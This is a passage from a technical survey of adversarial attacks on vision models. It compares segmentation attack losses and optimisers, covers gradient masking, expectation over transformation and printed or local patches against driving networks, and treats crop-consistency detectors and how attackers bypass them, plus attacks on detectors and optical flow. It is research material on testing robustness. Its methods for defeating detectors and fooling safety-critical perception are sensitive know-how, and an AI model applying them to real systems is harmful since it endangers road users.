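*RP-PGD* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested reversion directly, running 100 steps, again with a fixed step size of 0.01, against an adversarially trained PSPNet on Pascal VOC. Attacking only pixels that had never flipped left an mIoU of 13.37%. Also attacking pixels that had been correct at the start and had flipped at least once lowered it to 10.06%. Pixels that were wrong before the attack did not need to be attacked, because fewer than 1% of them became correct during 100 steps of PGD.

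Zhang and colleagues liken the weaker version to DAG, but their version permanently stops attacking a pixel once its prediction has flipped. DAG and masked cross-entropy target a pixel again as soon as it reverts to the correct prediction. The 3.3-point gap shows that many pixels do revert under a fixed step, but it probably overstates the harm from a mask that readmits them.

Croce and colleagues conjecture that an attack can safely ignore flipped pixels at large perturbation budgets, because most of them are far from the decision boundary and rarely become correct again. At small budgets, many flipped pixels are only just misclassified, so the attack has to keep them that way while it tries to flip others.

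The later results of Matyasko and colleagues fit this. They ran all the losses with AutoPGD and the same shrinking budget, in 21 combinations of model and budget. Masked cross-entropy left lower accuracy than SegPGD in 15 of them. The six exceptions were the tests at 4/255 and 8/255 on the three PIR-AT models, where the attacks often left most of the initially correct pixels correct. On the Pascal VOC model at 4/255, masked cross-entropy was slightly weaker than plain cross-entropy, leaving 89.2% accuracy instead of 89.0%.

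Reversion therefore seems to be real, and how much it weakens the attack depends on the optimiser and the budget. This is partly an inference, because Croce and colleagues varied the budget schedule separately but not the step size or where they apply the mask.

### The losses under one optimiser

The table shows the pixel accuracy for each loss in the tests by Matyasko and colleagues. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The average rank covers all 21 combinations, and a rank of 1 is the strongest.

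| Model and budget | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked | Tsallis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, PSPNet, DDC-AT, 0.5/255 | 42.2 | 36.2 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet, DDC-AT, 1/255 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, PIR-AT, 4/255 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, PIR-AT, 8/255 | 77.2 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
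| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, PIR-AT, 12/255 | 53.1 | 35.9 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, PIR-AT, 8/255 | 39.8 | 34.3 | 34.0 | 34.4 | 36.0 | 34.0 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, PIR-AT, 12/255 | 19.8 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Average rank | 5.95 | 4.05 | 2.81 | 3.71 | 2.43 | 1.38 |

TsallisPGD had the best average rank and was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, in 16 of the 21 combinations. Its lead was usually small. On the Pascal VOC model at 12/255, replacing cross-entropy with masked cross-entropy lowered accuracy by 21.6 points, and switching from masked cross-entropy to TsallisPGD lowered it by another 0.8 points. On the DDC-AT model for Cityscapes at 1/255, TsallisPGD was weaker than three of the other losses.

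Matyasko and colleagues also chose the range for $q$ from six candidates, using the same kinds of models and validation images from the same three datasets. They kept that range for every test, which is fair, but SegPGD's schedule had no comparable tuning. A difference of less than a point doesn't justify much confidence that one loss is better for a new model.

For mIoU, TsallisPGD still ranks first, with an average of 1.57, but CosPGD comes second at 2.57, ahead of masked cross-entropy at 2.76. None of these attacks uses the class weights that Croce and colleagues designed for mIoU.

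The way the weight falls at flipped pixels seems to explain much of the pattern. In the two-pixel example, B's weight relative to A's is about 9.9 under CosPGD and 9.1 under Tsallis with $q$ fixed at 0. On the Pascal VOC model at 12/255, CosPGD left 34.6% accuracy and $q = 0$ left 34.2%. At 8/255 both left 73.1%. The Jensen-Shannon loss, which keeps more weight on flipped pixels, behaves much like $q = 0.5$, with 38.4% and 38.5% at 12/255 and 74.0% and 73.9% at 8/255. The losses have different origins, but on this model those with similar weights had similar effects. (The fixed-$q$ runs come from a separate experiment, in which plain cross-entropy left 52.4% instead of 53.1%, so tiny differences mean little.)

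### How much depends on the optimiser

CosPGD looked much weaker in the comparison that Croce and colleagues published in 2024. It left 56.6% accuracy on nearly the same Pascal VOC model at the same budget, which made it a weaker attack than plain cross-entropy was in 2026. The 2024 table is useful because two of the losses used the same kind of optimiser in both years and two did not.

| Loss | Accuracy left in 2024 | Accuracy left in 2026 |
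|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% | 35.9% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5% | 31.5% |

Both papers ran the Jensen-Shannon and masked losses with AutoPGD and the shrinking budget, and their results agree to within 0.2 points. Croce and colleagues had run SegPGD and CosPGD using PGD with a fixed step of 0.006, about an eighth of the budget. They extrapolated this step size from a search at smaller budgets.

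SegPGD gives the clearer estimate of the optimiser's effect because its loss was the same in both years. The newer optimiser lowered accuracy by a further 9.4 points, which is more than the 7.7 points between the strongest and weakest of the five alternatives to cross-entropy on this model in the 2026 comparison. Masked cross-entropy's lead over SegPGD shrank from 13.8 points to 4.4 once both used the same optimiser, so about two thirds of the original lead didn't come from the loss.

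Another possible cause of the change for CosPGD is a difference in implementation. No official code was available in 2024, so Croce and colleagues wrote their own version, which passed the scores through a sigmoid before taking the cosine. The published attack uses softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A sigmoid treats each class separately, so the true class can keep a high value even after another class overtakes it, and the misclassified pixel then keeps too much weight.

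Results on ADE20K suggest that this mattered a lot. For a UPerNet at 12/255, accuracy under SegPGD barely changed between the two papers, from 5.5% to 5.3%, while accuracy under CosPGD fell from 19.5% to 3.9%. If the optimiser made so little difference to SegPGD, it probably doesn't explain most of the 15.6-point drop for CosPGD. A tester who compares a new loss with older attacks should therefore run them all with the same optimiser and check each one against its original code.

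### Why one loss is not enough

Matyasko and colleagues ran the Tsallis loss with fixed values of $q$ before settling on a sweep. The table gives the Pascal VOC model's remaining accuracy. The last column combines several of these runs by keeping the most damaging perturbation for each image.

| Budget | $q=-3$ | $q=-2$ | $q=-1$ | $q=0$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=1$ | Best for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
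| 4/255 | 90.0 | 89.7 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 |
| 8/255 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| 12/255 | 32.3 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 38.5 | 52.4 | 27.2 |

The best value of $q$ falls from 0.5 to 0 to −1 as the budget grows, and the order was the same for the Segmenter model on ADE20K. A small budget can probably flip only pixels near the decision boundary, so weight on confident pixels is wasted. A large budget can flip most of the image, and the pixels still predicted correctly are then the confident ones.

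At 12/255, the combination reaches 27.2%, 4.3 points below the best fixed value and 3.5 below the single run that sweeps $q$. Different images are evidently vulnerable to different weightings, and sweeping through them in one run gives only part of the benefit. Some of the gain would come from making several attempts per image with any loss, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of varying the weighting.

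A loss that is weak by itself can still strengthen an attack, which is why testing uses an ensemble of losses. Croce and colleagues found that masked cross-entropy left 31.5% on this model and the Jensen-Shannon loss left 38.6%, but taking the stronger attack for each image left 29.4%.

### Starting with the least confident pixels

EroSeg, the erosion attack that Song and colleagues published in January 2026, seems to go in the opposite direction from TsallisPGD. It begins with pixels that are correct but uncertain and adds more confident ones later. At step $t$ the attack includes correct pixels whose confidence is below

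$$\tau_t = 1 - (1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t},$$

with $\tau_0 = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.8$. It uses cross-entropy on those pixels, with a weight of 0.7 for foreground and 0.3 for background.

Song and colleagues argue that a segmentation network uses a pixel's surroundings to correct errors, so an attack should start at weak points and spread to their more stable neighbours. But the formula uses only the network's confidence at each pixel, not the pixel's position, so the attack spreads outwards in the image to the extent that uncertain pixels lie along object boundaries and in complex textures, where they are more common.

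The threshold also rises quickly, from 0.91 at the first step to 0.98 at the third and 0.996 at the fifth. After that, EroSeg is almost the same as masked cross-entropy with extra weight on the foreground. In the two-pixel example, B's confidence of 0.90 is above the initial threshold of 0.8 but below the 0.91 that applies at the first step. EroSeg would therefore attack B immediately, leave out A and lower $v$.

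On undefended DeepLabV3 and PSPNet models for Pascal VOC, ten steps of EroSeg at a budget of 8/255 brought mIoU below 3%, while ten steps of PGD brought it to 8.6% and 8.1%. Song and colleagues report that EroSeg outperformed SegPGD, CosPGD and the attack by Zhang and colleagues at every number of steps from 3 to 50. They did not compare it with the masked or Jensen-Shannon losses, so it is unclear whether the rising threshold adds anything to the mask. Some of the advantage may come from the foreground weight, since 20 of the 21 classes in the mIoU are foreground.

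EroSeg conflicts with TsallisPGD less than it appears from their descriptions. TsallisPGD favours confident pixels only relative to flipped ones. Even at $q = -2$, its weight peaks at a probability of 0.75 and is about eleven times smaller at 0.99, so, like EroSeg, it mostly skips the most confident pixels at first. EroSeg's initial threshold of 0.91 includes the pixels at that peak. Song and colleagues found that attacking only pixels with a confidence of 1 had little effect, partly because the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes there.

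The two attacks proceed in different orders. EroSeg moves from uncertain to confident pixels within a few steps, while TsallisPGD moves its peak from 0.75 down to zero over 300 steps. Starting with pixels that flip easily makes sense when the attack has only ten steps and the model has no defence. With 300 steps against a robust model, there is time to work on pixels that are harder to flip. Matyasko and colleagues tried only schedules in which $q$ rises, so their experiments don't show whether the opposite order would do worse.

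## Allowing for context, image scale and post-processing in the network

Even a well-chosen loss gives a weak attack if its gradient leaves out part of the network. Some segmentation networks process the image at several sizes, smooth the predicted labels at the end, or pool information from the whole scene. An attacker who ignores one of these steps may wrongly conclude that the network is robust.

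Arnab and colleagues made the first broad study of context, image scale and post-processing in networks under attack. They attacked eight architectures on 346 Pascal VOC images and 500 Cityscapes images, using one-step and iterative versions of both FGSM and the least-likely class method. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25/255 to 32/255, and even the smallest reduced every network's mIoU by at least 9% of its clean value.

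The size of a network made little difference. On Cityscapes at 8/255, the iterated untargeted attack left E-Net (1.5 MB of weights) with 5.7% mIoU and DilatedNet (over 500 MB) with 5.1%. The backbone, the classifier the network is built on, seemed to matter more. On Pascal VOC at 8/255, FCN-8s kept 32.0% mIoU under FGSM with a ResNet backbone, which has connections that skip layers, and 19.9% with VGG. Under the iterated untargeted attack, these figures were 14.2% and 10.0%, so much of the gap came from the weakness of FGSM.

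For safety-critical uses, Arnab and colleagues recommended networks like DeepLab v2, which combines a ResNet backbone with several image scales. Later results cast doubt on that advice. In 2025, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* evaluated 76 trained segmentation models and found that attacks at 8/255 made almost all of them fail completely.

### Attacking every scale at once

DeepLab v2 segments the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size with the same weights. It then enlarges the three results and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel. Arnab and colleagues computed perturbations on each scale separately and on the complete network, and tested each perturbation on all four. The table gives the percentage of clean mIoU that remains after the iterated least-likely class attack on Pascal VOC at 8/255.

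| Perturbation computed on | Tested at 50% | Tested at 75% | Tested at 100% | Tested on the complete network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% scale | 18.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| 75% scale | 92.0 | 17.9 | 79.0 | 90.2 |
| 100% scale | 96.9 | 89.9 | 15.5 | 91.9 |
| All three scales | 20.0 | 20.4 | 16.8 | 21.5 |

An attack that uses the gradient from the full-size image alone leaves the complete network with 91.9% of its score. Using the gradient from all three scales reduces this to 21.5%, and the resulting perturbation harms performance at each single scale almost as much as one made for that scale.

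Arnab and colleagues attribute this to convolutional networks not being invariant to scale, so a resized pattern produces quite different activations. They saw the same effect when they ran FCN-8s at three sizes, although it had been trained at only one. The combined network kept 85.2% of its score under a perturbation computed at full size, and 20.0% under one computed over all three sizes. The protection therefore comes from running the network at several sizes and doesn't require special training.

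FGSM perturbations depend less on scale. The complete DeepLab v2 kept 62.3% of its score when they were computed from the full-size image, and 53.1% when they were computed from all scales. A tester who tried only FGSM could easily underestimate how much the scales matter.

Using three scales still helped somewhat when the attack covered every scale. Under the iterated untargeted attack at 8/255, DeepLab v2 kept an mIoU of 20.9% with three scales and 13.1% with one. The attack took only ten steps, so a longer one might have eliminated the difference.

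### Blur, compression and colour changes

A system may also alter the image before segmenting it. Arnab and colleagues tried four random alterations on the three-scale DeepLab v2: JPEG compression, Gaussian blur, colour shifts and conversion to grey with random weights for the three colour channels. On clean images, these changed the mIoU by at most about two percentage points.

All four seemed to protect the network against a perturbation computed without them. To test the protection properly, Arnab and colleagues averaged the gradient over the changes that might occur:

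$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\Big\{x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\, \nabla_x L_{seg}\big(f(\tau(x_t)),\, y_{LL}\big)\Big)\Big\}$$

Here $\tau$ is a randomly drawn transformation, and the attack estimates the expectation from ten samples. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). JPEG compression involves rounding, which has no useful gradient, so on the backward pass the attack treats compression as if it left the image unchanged. The table gives the mIoU after the attack at 8/255.

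| Change to the input | Attack ignores the change | Attack averages over the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | n/a |
| JPEG compression | 47.7% | 19.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 43.5% | 18.4% |
| Colour shifts | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Random grey conversion | 25.2% | 13.6% |

Compression and blur still help by three or four points, and the other two changes no longer help at all.

Keeping secret how the system changes the image is an unreliable defence, because guessing the wrong change weakens some attacks but not others. Perturbations computed for JPEG compression left 50.0% mIoU when the system converted the image to grey instead. But perturbations computed for grey conversion left only 17.4% under JPEG compression, lower than the 19.7% left by those computed for JPEG itself.

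### Random fields and missing gradients

Some segmentation networks end with a conditional random field (CRF), a smoothing step that encourages pixels to share a label if they are close together or similar in colour. CRF-RNN, for example, is FCN-8s with a CRF added as an extra layer. Adversarial noise usually varies sharply from pixel to pixel, so one might expect smoothing to remove its effect.

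CRF-RNN was clearly more robust than FCN-8s to untargeted attacks on Pascal VOC, but robustness did not rise when Arnab and colleagues increased the amount of smoothing. Robustness was instead associated with confidence. The average probability of the top class was 99.1% for CRF-RNN and 95.2% for FCN-8s. More confident predictions have a smaller loss, which Arnab and colleagues argue leaves the attack with too little gradient to follow.

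FGSM ignores the overall size of the gradient, so the relative weights of the pixels probably matter more. Under cross-entropy, a correct pixel has a weight of about 0.009 at 99.1% confidence and 0.048 at 95.2%. The random field would therefore make pixels that are still correct count about a fifth as much as before, relative to those already wrong. A pixel whose computed probability rounds to exactly 1 contributes nothing.

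This is a case of *gradient masking*, in which a network provides little useful gradient for an attack but remains vulnerable to the perturbation itself. Arnab and colleagues confirmed this in two ways. First, they computed FGSM perturbations on FCN-8s, which lacks the random field, and applied them to CRF-RNN. These did more damage than perturbations computed on CRF-RNN itself. Second, they used the least-likely class method. The network assigns the target class almost no probability, so the loss is high and its gradient is strong. Under this attack, CRF-RNN was hardly more robust than FCN-8s.

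DeepLab v2 gave the same results with a random field that was not part of its training. For any network with a final smoothing step, it therefore makes sense to compute the attack both with and without that step and to include a targeted attack.

### One step or many on Cityscapes

Single-step attacks looked surprisingly strong on Cityscapes because the comparison changed both the number of steps and the attack's aim. Arnab and colleagues attribute the result to the dataset, but their iterated attack aimed at the least likely class, while the single-step FGSM was untargeted. Their appendix reports all four combinations of aim and number of steps, with the following mIoU scores for PSPNet, which scores 74.4% before any attack.

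| Budget | Untargeted, one step | Untargeted, iterated | Least likely class, one step | Least likely class, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 36.3% | 16.4% | 39.5% | 26.1% |
| 8/255 | 16.0% | 8.9% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| 16/255 | 2.8% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 11.5% |
| 32/255 | 1.9% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 8.8% |

At 8/255, the two untargeted columns show the iterated attack well ahead. Across all six Cityscapes networks and the budgets from 1/255 up, the single untargeted step won in only 8 of 36 cases, never by more than about three points. Five of those cases were at 32/255, where little of the segmentation was left under either attack. (Below 1/255, the rule for the number of steps gives the iterated attack only one step, so the two are identical.)

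The choice of target explains much, but not all, of this surprising result. With the least likely class as the target, a single step still beat the iterated attack on PSPNet by almost nine points at 16/255. This may be because the step rule allows only 20 steps of one pixel level each at that budget, so a pixel value that changes direction more than twice can't reach the edge of the budget, whereas FGSM moves every value there in one step.

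Later work supports the iterated attack but doesn't fully settle the matter. Bär and colleagues also found the single step stronger, and they kept the aim fixed. But they used the same step rule, and their ICNet is one of the two networks on which the untargeted single step had already been stronger at 16/255. Gu and colleagues later reduced an undefended PSPNet on Cityscapes to 0.3% mIoU with PGD at 8/255, far below the 16.0% that FGSM left here. They used a different PSPNet, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the early iterated attacks were too short. There is little reason left to think that Cityscapes favours single steps.

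### How far a local perturbation reaches

Many attacks change the whole image, which requires access to the camera's output. An attacker on the street can change only part of the scene, and often can't change the object they want to hide. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested whether perturbing one part of an image can change the labels in another.

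Their attack uses two masks. The mask $M$ marks the pixels that the attacker may change, and the set $F$ contains those whose labels should change. The attack minimizes

$$\sum_{i \in F} L\big(f(x + M \odot \delta)_i,\, y^{tar}_i\big) + \sum_{i \notin F} L\big(f(x + M \odot \delta)_i,\, y^{pred}_i\big),$$

where $M \odot \delta$ is the perturbation with everything outside the mask set to zero. In an indirect attack, the two regions don't overlap. For example, the attacker changes only roads and buildings, and the target map gives each car the label of the nearest background.

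A perturbation can affect distant pixels because the network combines information from different parts of the image. PSPNet pools features over regions of several sizes. PSANet links every position in its feature map to every other, and DANet sums features from all positions, weighted by attention.

Nakka and Salzmann measured the perturbation's reach by keeping it at least a given distance from all moving objects in Cityscapes images of 1024 by 512 pixels. The table gives the share of the objects' pixels that took the target label. The attack stopped at 90%, so higher values were not possible.

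| Network | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

FCN, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet have the same ResNet backbone, so the differences between them come mainly from what follows it. The rapid drop for FCN fits the small effective receptive field that Luo and colleagues described.

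Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks. In their small sample, the use of context explains this sensitivity better than accuracy does. DRN, which widens its receptive field with dilated convolutions, had a slightly lower clean mIoU than FCN (64% against 66%) but was more vulnerable at every distance up to 150 pixels.

The attacker can also search for the most effective places to perturb. Nakka and Salzmann divided the static background into blocks of 120 by 60 pixels and added a penalty that pushes the perturbation in most blocks to zero. They then kept only the strongest blocks and optimized the perturbation again. Perturbing 5% of the background relabelled 44% of the moving objects' pixels on PSANet and 21% on PSPNet, but only 1% on FCN.

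A single patch that works on all images is harder to make. Nakka and Salzmann trained an untargeted patch for the centre of the image on 100 images from the Cityscapes validation set and tested it on the other 400. A patch covering 2.3% of the image changed 60% of the labels on PSANet, but 11% on PSPNet and 4% on FCN. A patch covering 9% changed 90%, 83% and 18%, respectively. They describe both PSANet and PSPNet as vulnerable to the 2.3% patch, which overstates PSPNet's vulnerability.

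These universal patches were also clearly visible. Where their strength is given, they changed pixel values by up to 30% of the full brightness range, or about 77/255.

### Printed patches

A patch in the street has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, therefore uses EOT to average the gradient over random positions, sizes, brightness levels and noise. It attacks networks that run fast enough for use in a car, first on Cityscapes images, then in the driving simulator CARLA and finally outdoors with a printed billboard.

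They also changed the loss. Pixels inside the patch don't count, and the remaining pixels form two groups, the correct ones $C$ and the wrong ones $W$, whose gradients the attack scales to the same length before adding them:

$$\gamma\, \frac{\nabla_\delta L_C}{\|\nabla_\delta L_C\|_2} + (1-\gamma)\, \frac{\nabla_\delta L_W}{\|\nabla_\delta L_W\|_2}$$

The factor $\gamma$ is the share of pixels outside the patch that are still classified correctly. The attack therefore focuses on the correct pixels at first and gradually gives more weight to the wrong ones, much like SegPGD. The scaling keeps a few badly misclassified pixels from dominating the sum. Nesti and colleagues report stronger patches with this loss than with plain cross-entropy.

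Patches optimized without random transformations worked well when pasted into Cityscapes images but had no adversarial effect in the simulator. Patches optimized with random transformations (EOT) were weaker on Cityscapes but had a limited effect in the simulator and on the street. The printed patch was a 1 by 2 metre poster optimized on ICNet, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023). Nesti and colleagues found the attacks "notably less effective in the real world" and questioned their practical relevance for driving.

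Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, extended the tests to targeted attacks and to several patches at once. Two patches did more damage than one, but the effect often stayed close to the patch for both digital and printed patches, so printing is only part of the reason. They note that real-time networks usually lack the elaborate modules of the networks in earlier studies. A digital patch that changes most of PSANet's output may therefore have only a local effect on the kind of network used in a car.

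### Reach in transformers

Transformers use attention throughout the encoder, so a local perturbation could in principle influence distant pixels from an early stage. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) noted that patch attacks on vision transformers had mostly targeted classification. *OmniPatch* (2026) presents a universal patch that works against both transformer and convolutional segmentation networks. Attention therefore doesn't make a network immune to local attacks, but this result alone doesn't show how far from the patch the effect reaches.

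The large comparison in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* used attacks on the whole image. Its transformer backbones coped significantly better than convolutional ones with ordinary corruptions such as fog and blur, but that is weak evidence about attacks. At 8/255, almost every network of either kind failed, so there were no differences to compare. Under a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, large versions of SegFormer and of InternImage, which is convolutional, kept some accuracy, so size may matter more here than attention. A test like the one by Nakka and Salzmann, with the perturbation held at a fixed distance from the objects, would compare the two designs more directly.

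### Detecting attacks by comparing crops

A defender can also use context. Xiao et al. cut two overlapping 512 by 512 pixel squares from the image, segment each separately and compare the labels in the overlap. The second square is shifted by only 32 to 64 pixels in each direction, so the two share at least three quarters of their area. The labels mostly agree on a clean image but often differ on an attacked one, presumably because the perturbation was computed for pixels in their full surroundings and cropping removes some of those surroundings.

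The detector averages the mIoU between the two sets of labels over $K$ random pairs and raises an alarm if the average is too low. Xiao et al. tested it on two networks against DAG and Houdini, another segmentation attack, with target maps such as "Kitty". With one pair of crops, the area under the ROC curve was between 92% and 97% for Houdini on Cityscapes. With five or more pairs, it was 100% for both attacks.

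Comparing the segmentation before and after blurring the image worked about as well at first. But an attacker who knows about the blur can add it to the network as an extra layer and compute the gradient through it. This reduced the detector's area under the curve to 0% in some settings, so attacked images scored as more consistent than clean ones.

Xiao et al. attacked the crop detector by drawing $K$ random crops at each step and adding their gradients to that of the whole image. The attack ran for 300 steps, about three times as long as the ordinary attack, and could change pixel values by about 15 levels (root mean square). With 50 pairs of crops, detection stayed at 100% on Cityscapes and fell no lower than 93% on BDD100K. Xiao et al. attribute this to the very large number of possible crops.

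Randomness alone is not a convincing explanation, since Arnab and colleagues defeated random blur and compression with the same kind of averaging. The attacker's aim may have mattered more. The perturbation had to produce the matching part of a complete false scene in every crop, which is much harder than hiding a few cars.

Local attacks evaded the detector even though they weren't designed to. When Nakka and Salzmann ran it with 50 crops of 256 by 256 pixels, its area under the curve was 89 to 100% for attacks on the whole image but only 50 to 71% for their local ones, at worst no better than guessing. They suggest that most crops of a locally attacked image look statistically normal.

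That can't be the whole reason, because the universal patch changed 60% of PSANet's labels and the detector still reached only 65%. Two heavily overlapping crops usually both contain the patch or both miss it, so their predicted labels may match even when they are wrong.

Nakka and Salzmann instead proposed a detector that measures how far the network's internal features at each position lie from those typical of each class in training images. On the same local attacks, it reached between 87 and 100%. Those attacks were not designed to keep the features looking normal, so the result is comparable to the first test of the blur detector, before the attacker took the blur into account.

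## Adapting the attack to boxes, motion, depth and prompted masks

A segmentation attack can rely on a fixed set of pixels, each with a class that is right or wrong. An object detector's set of outputs varies from image to image. Networks that predict motion or depth have no classes, and promptable models need a click, a box or a phrase from a user before they can segment. Computing a gradient is still easy in all these cases, but the attacker has to rethink what the loss should measure.

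### Boxes that move when the image changes

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Xie and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, in which a region proposal network suggests boxes that may contain an object and a second stage classifies each box. Many suggestions cover the same object, so the detector prunes them with non-maximum suppression. It goes through the boxes from most to least confident and drops any box whose IoU with a box already kept exceeds a threshold.

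At a threshold of 0.70, about 300 proposals per image remain. The obvious adaptation, which treats them like 300 pixels and raises the loss until all are misclassified, can fail because the proposals also depend on the image. The perturbed image produces a new set of boxes, and the detector may classify those correctly even though the attack succeeded on every old one.

The number of possible boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels, so attacking them all is impractical. Xie and colleagues raised the suppression threshold to 0.90, which keeps near-duplicates and leaves about 3,000 proposals. Almost any box the detector might later propose is then only a few pixels from an attacked one, and the error tends to spread to it. From this pool, their DAG attack keeps the proposals that overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and give its class a confidence above 0.1. It therefore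 attacks fewer than 3,000 boxes and doesn't try to create false detections in empty background.

The table gives mean average precision (mAP), the usual detection score, which combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. Each detector uses a ZFNet or VGG backbone and was trained on one or two editions of Pascal VOC.

| Backbone | Training data | Clean mAP | With DAG's noise, shuffled | With DAG's noise |
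|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet | VOC 2007 | 58.70% | 58.33% | 3.61% |
| ZFNet | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07% | 60.94% | 1.95% |
| VGG | VOC 2007 | 69.14% | 68.68% | 5.92% |
| VGG | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07% | 71.97% | 3.36% |

More training data raised the clean score but lowered the score under attack. Denser proposals made the attack stronger and also slower to converge.

Xie and colleagues consider detectors harder to attack than segmentation networks because detectors have so many potential boxes, but their step counts don't clearly support this. With the 2007 training data, DAG needed an average of 47 steps for the ZFNet detector and 41 for the VGG one, both between its averages for the two segmentation networks.

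DAG stops when the detector misclassifies every box on the attack's list, which doesn't prove that the detector fails on the finished image. A tester has to rerun the whole detector on that image, including the proposal stage, and score the new boxes.

### Errors in pixels and metres

Optical flow is the apparent motion between two frames of a video. A flow network predicts a vector for each pixel, giving how far it moves horizontally and vertically. The standard measure is the end-point error, the distance between the tips of the predicted and the reference vector, averaged over all $N$ pixels:

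$$\mathrm{AEE}(f(x), y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|f(x)_i - y_i\|_2$$

A continuous prediction that is off by 0.3 pixels can't simply be classed as right or wrong. If "correct" means exactly equal to the reference, almost every pixel is wrong before the attack starts. Masked cross-entropy and SegPGD both depend on which pixels are already misclassified, so neither has a natural equivalent for continuous predictions.

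The gradient of the end-point error with respect to a predicted vector always has length 1, whether the vector is off by half a pixel or by fifty, so badly wrong pixels don't dominate the attack as they do under cross-entropy. With squared error, the gradient grows in proportion to the error, and an untargeted attack can again work mostly on pixels it has already ruined.

An untargeted attack on optical flow needs a reference flow to move away from. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses ten steps of PGD to maximize the end-point error from the true flow. When the true flow is unknown, it uses the network's own prediction on the clean frames as the reference. The error is then zero before any perturbation is added and gives no useful gradient, so the attack should start from a random perturbation.

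Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, distinguish the strength of a targeted attack from the robustness of the network. They measure strength as the distance between the attacked flow and the target, where smaller is stronger. They measure robustness as the distance between the attacked flow and the network's own clean prediction, where smaller is more robust. They leave the true flow out of both measures, partly because altering the frames may change it, and partly because they want to report accuracy separately.

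### A flow attack with a limit on total change

Two targets are common. The zero-flow target is a prediction that nothing moves. The negative-flow target reverses every vector in the clean prediction, so it differs for each scene and is twice as far from that prediction as zero flow is.

The attack by Schmalfuss and colleagues, PCFA, perturbs both frames and limits the Euclidean length of the two perturbations together. It minimizes

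$$\mathrm{AEE}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y^{tar}\big) + \mu \max\big(0,\ \|\delta\|_2^2 - \hat\epsilon^{\,2}\big),$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the length limit and $\mu$ a large constant. The second term is zero inside the limit and rises quickly outside it. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack can write each altered frame as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and optimize $w$, which may take any value. This replaces clipping. The optimizer is L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss, and it runs for 20 steps.

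Schmalfuss and colleagues tested the loss on driving scenes from KITTI, using RAFT, a network that repeatedly refines its flow estimate. They limited the root-mean-square change to 0.5% of the brightness range, or about 1.3/255. The table gives the remaining distance to the target in pixels, without clipping.

| Loss | Zero-flow target | Negative-flow target |
|---|---|---|
| End-point error | 3.54 | 18.84 |
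| Cosine similarity | 32.37 | 86.00 |

The two earlier flow attacks both used cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. A zero vector has no direction, so with the zero-flow target the loss gave no gradient and the perturbation never changed. The value of 32.37 is therefore the average length of the clean flow. The clean prediction must lie about 65 pixels, twice that length, from the negative-flow target. The cosine loss left the prediction farther from that target than no attack would have, because it can reverse the vectors but does not control their length. Squared error did better on the zero-flow target, at 7.46 pixels, but was still clearly worse than the end-point error.

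PCFA also brought the predicted flow closer to zero than iterated FGSM did on all five networks tested. Iterated FGSM took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel value could reach the limit of the budget only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step. The old step rule for segmentation attacks had a similar weakness.

The attacker can perturb the two input frames separately or use the same perturbation for both. With clipping, separate perturbations brought RAFT's output to 3.76 pixels from zero flow, and a shared perturbation brought it to 5.35. A single universal pair of perturbations for all scenes hardly worked, leaving the output 28.88 pixels from zero flow.

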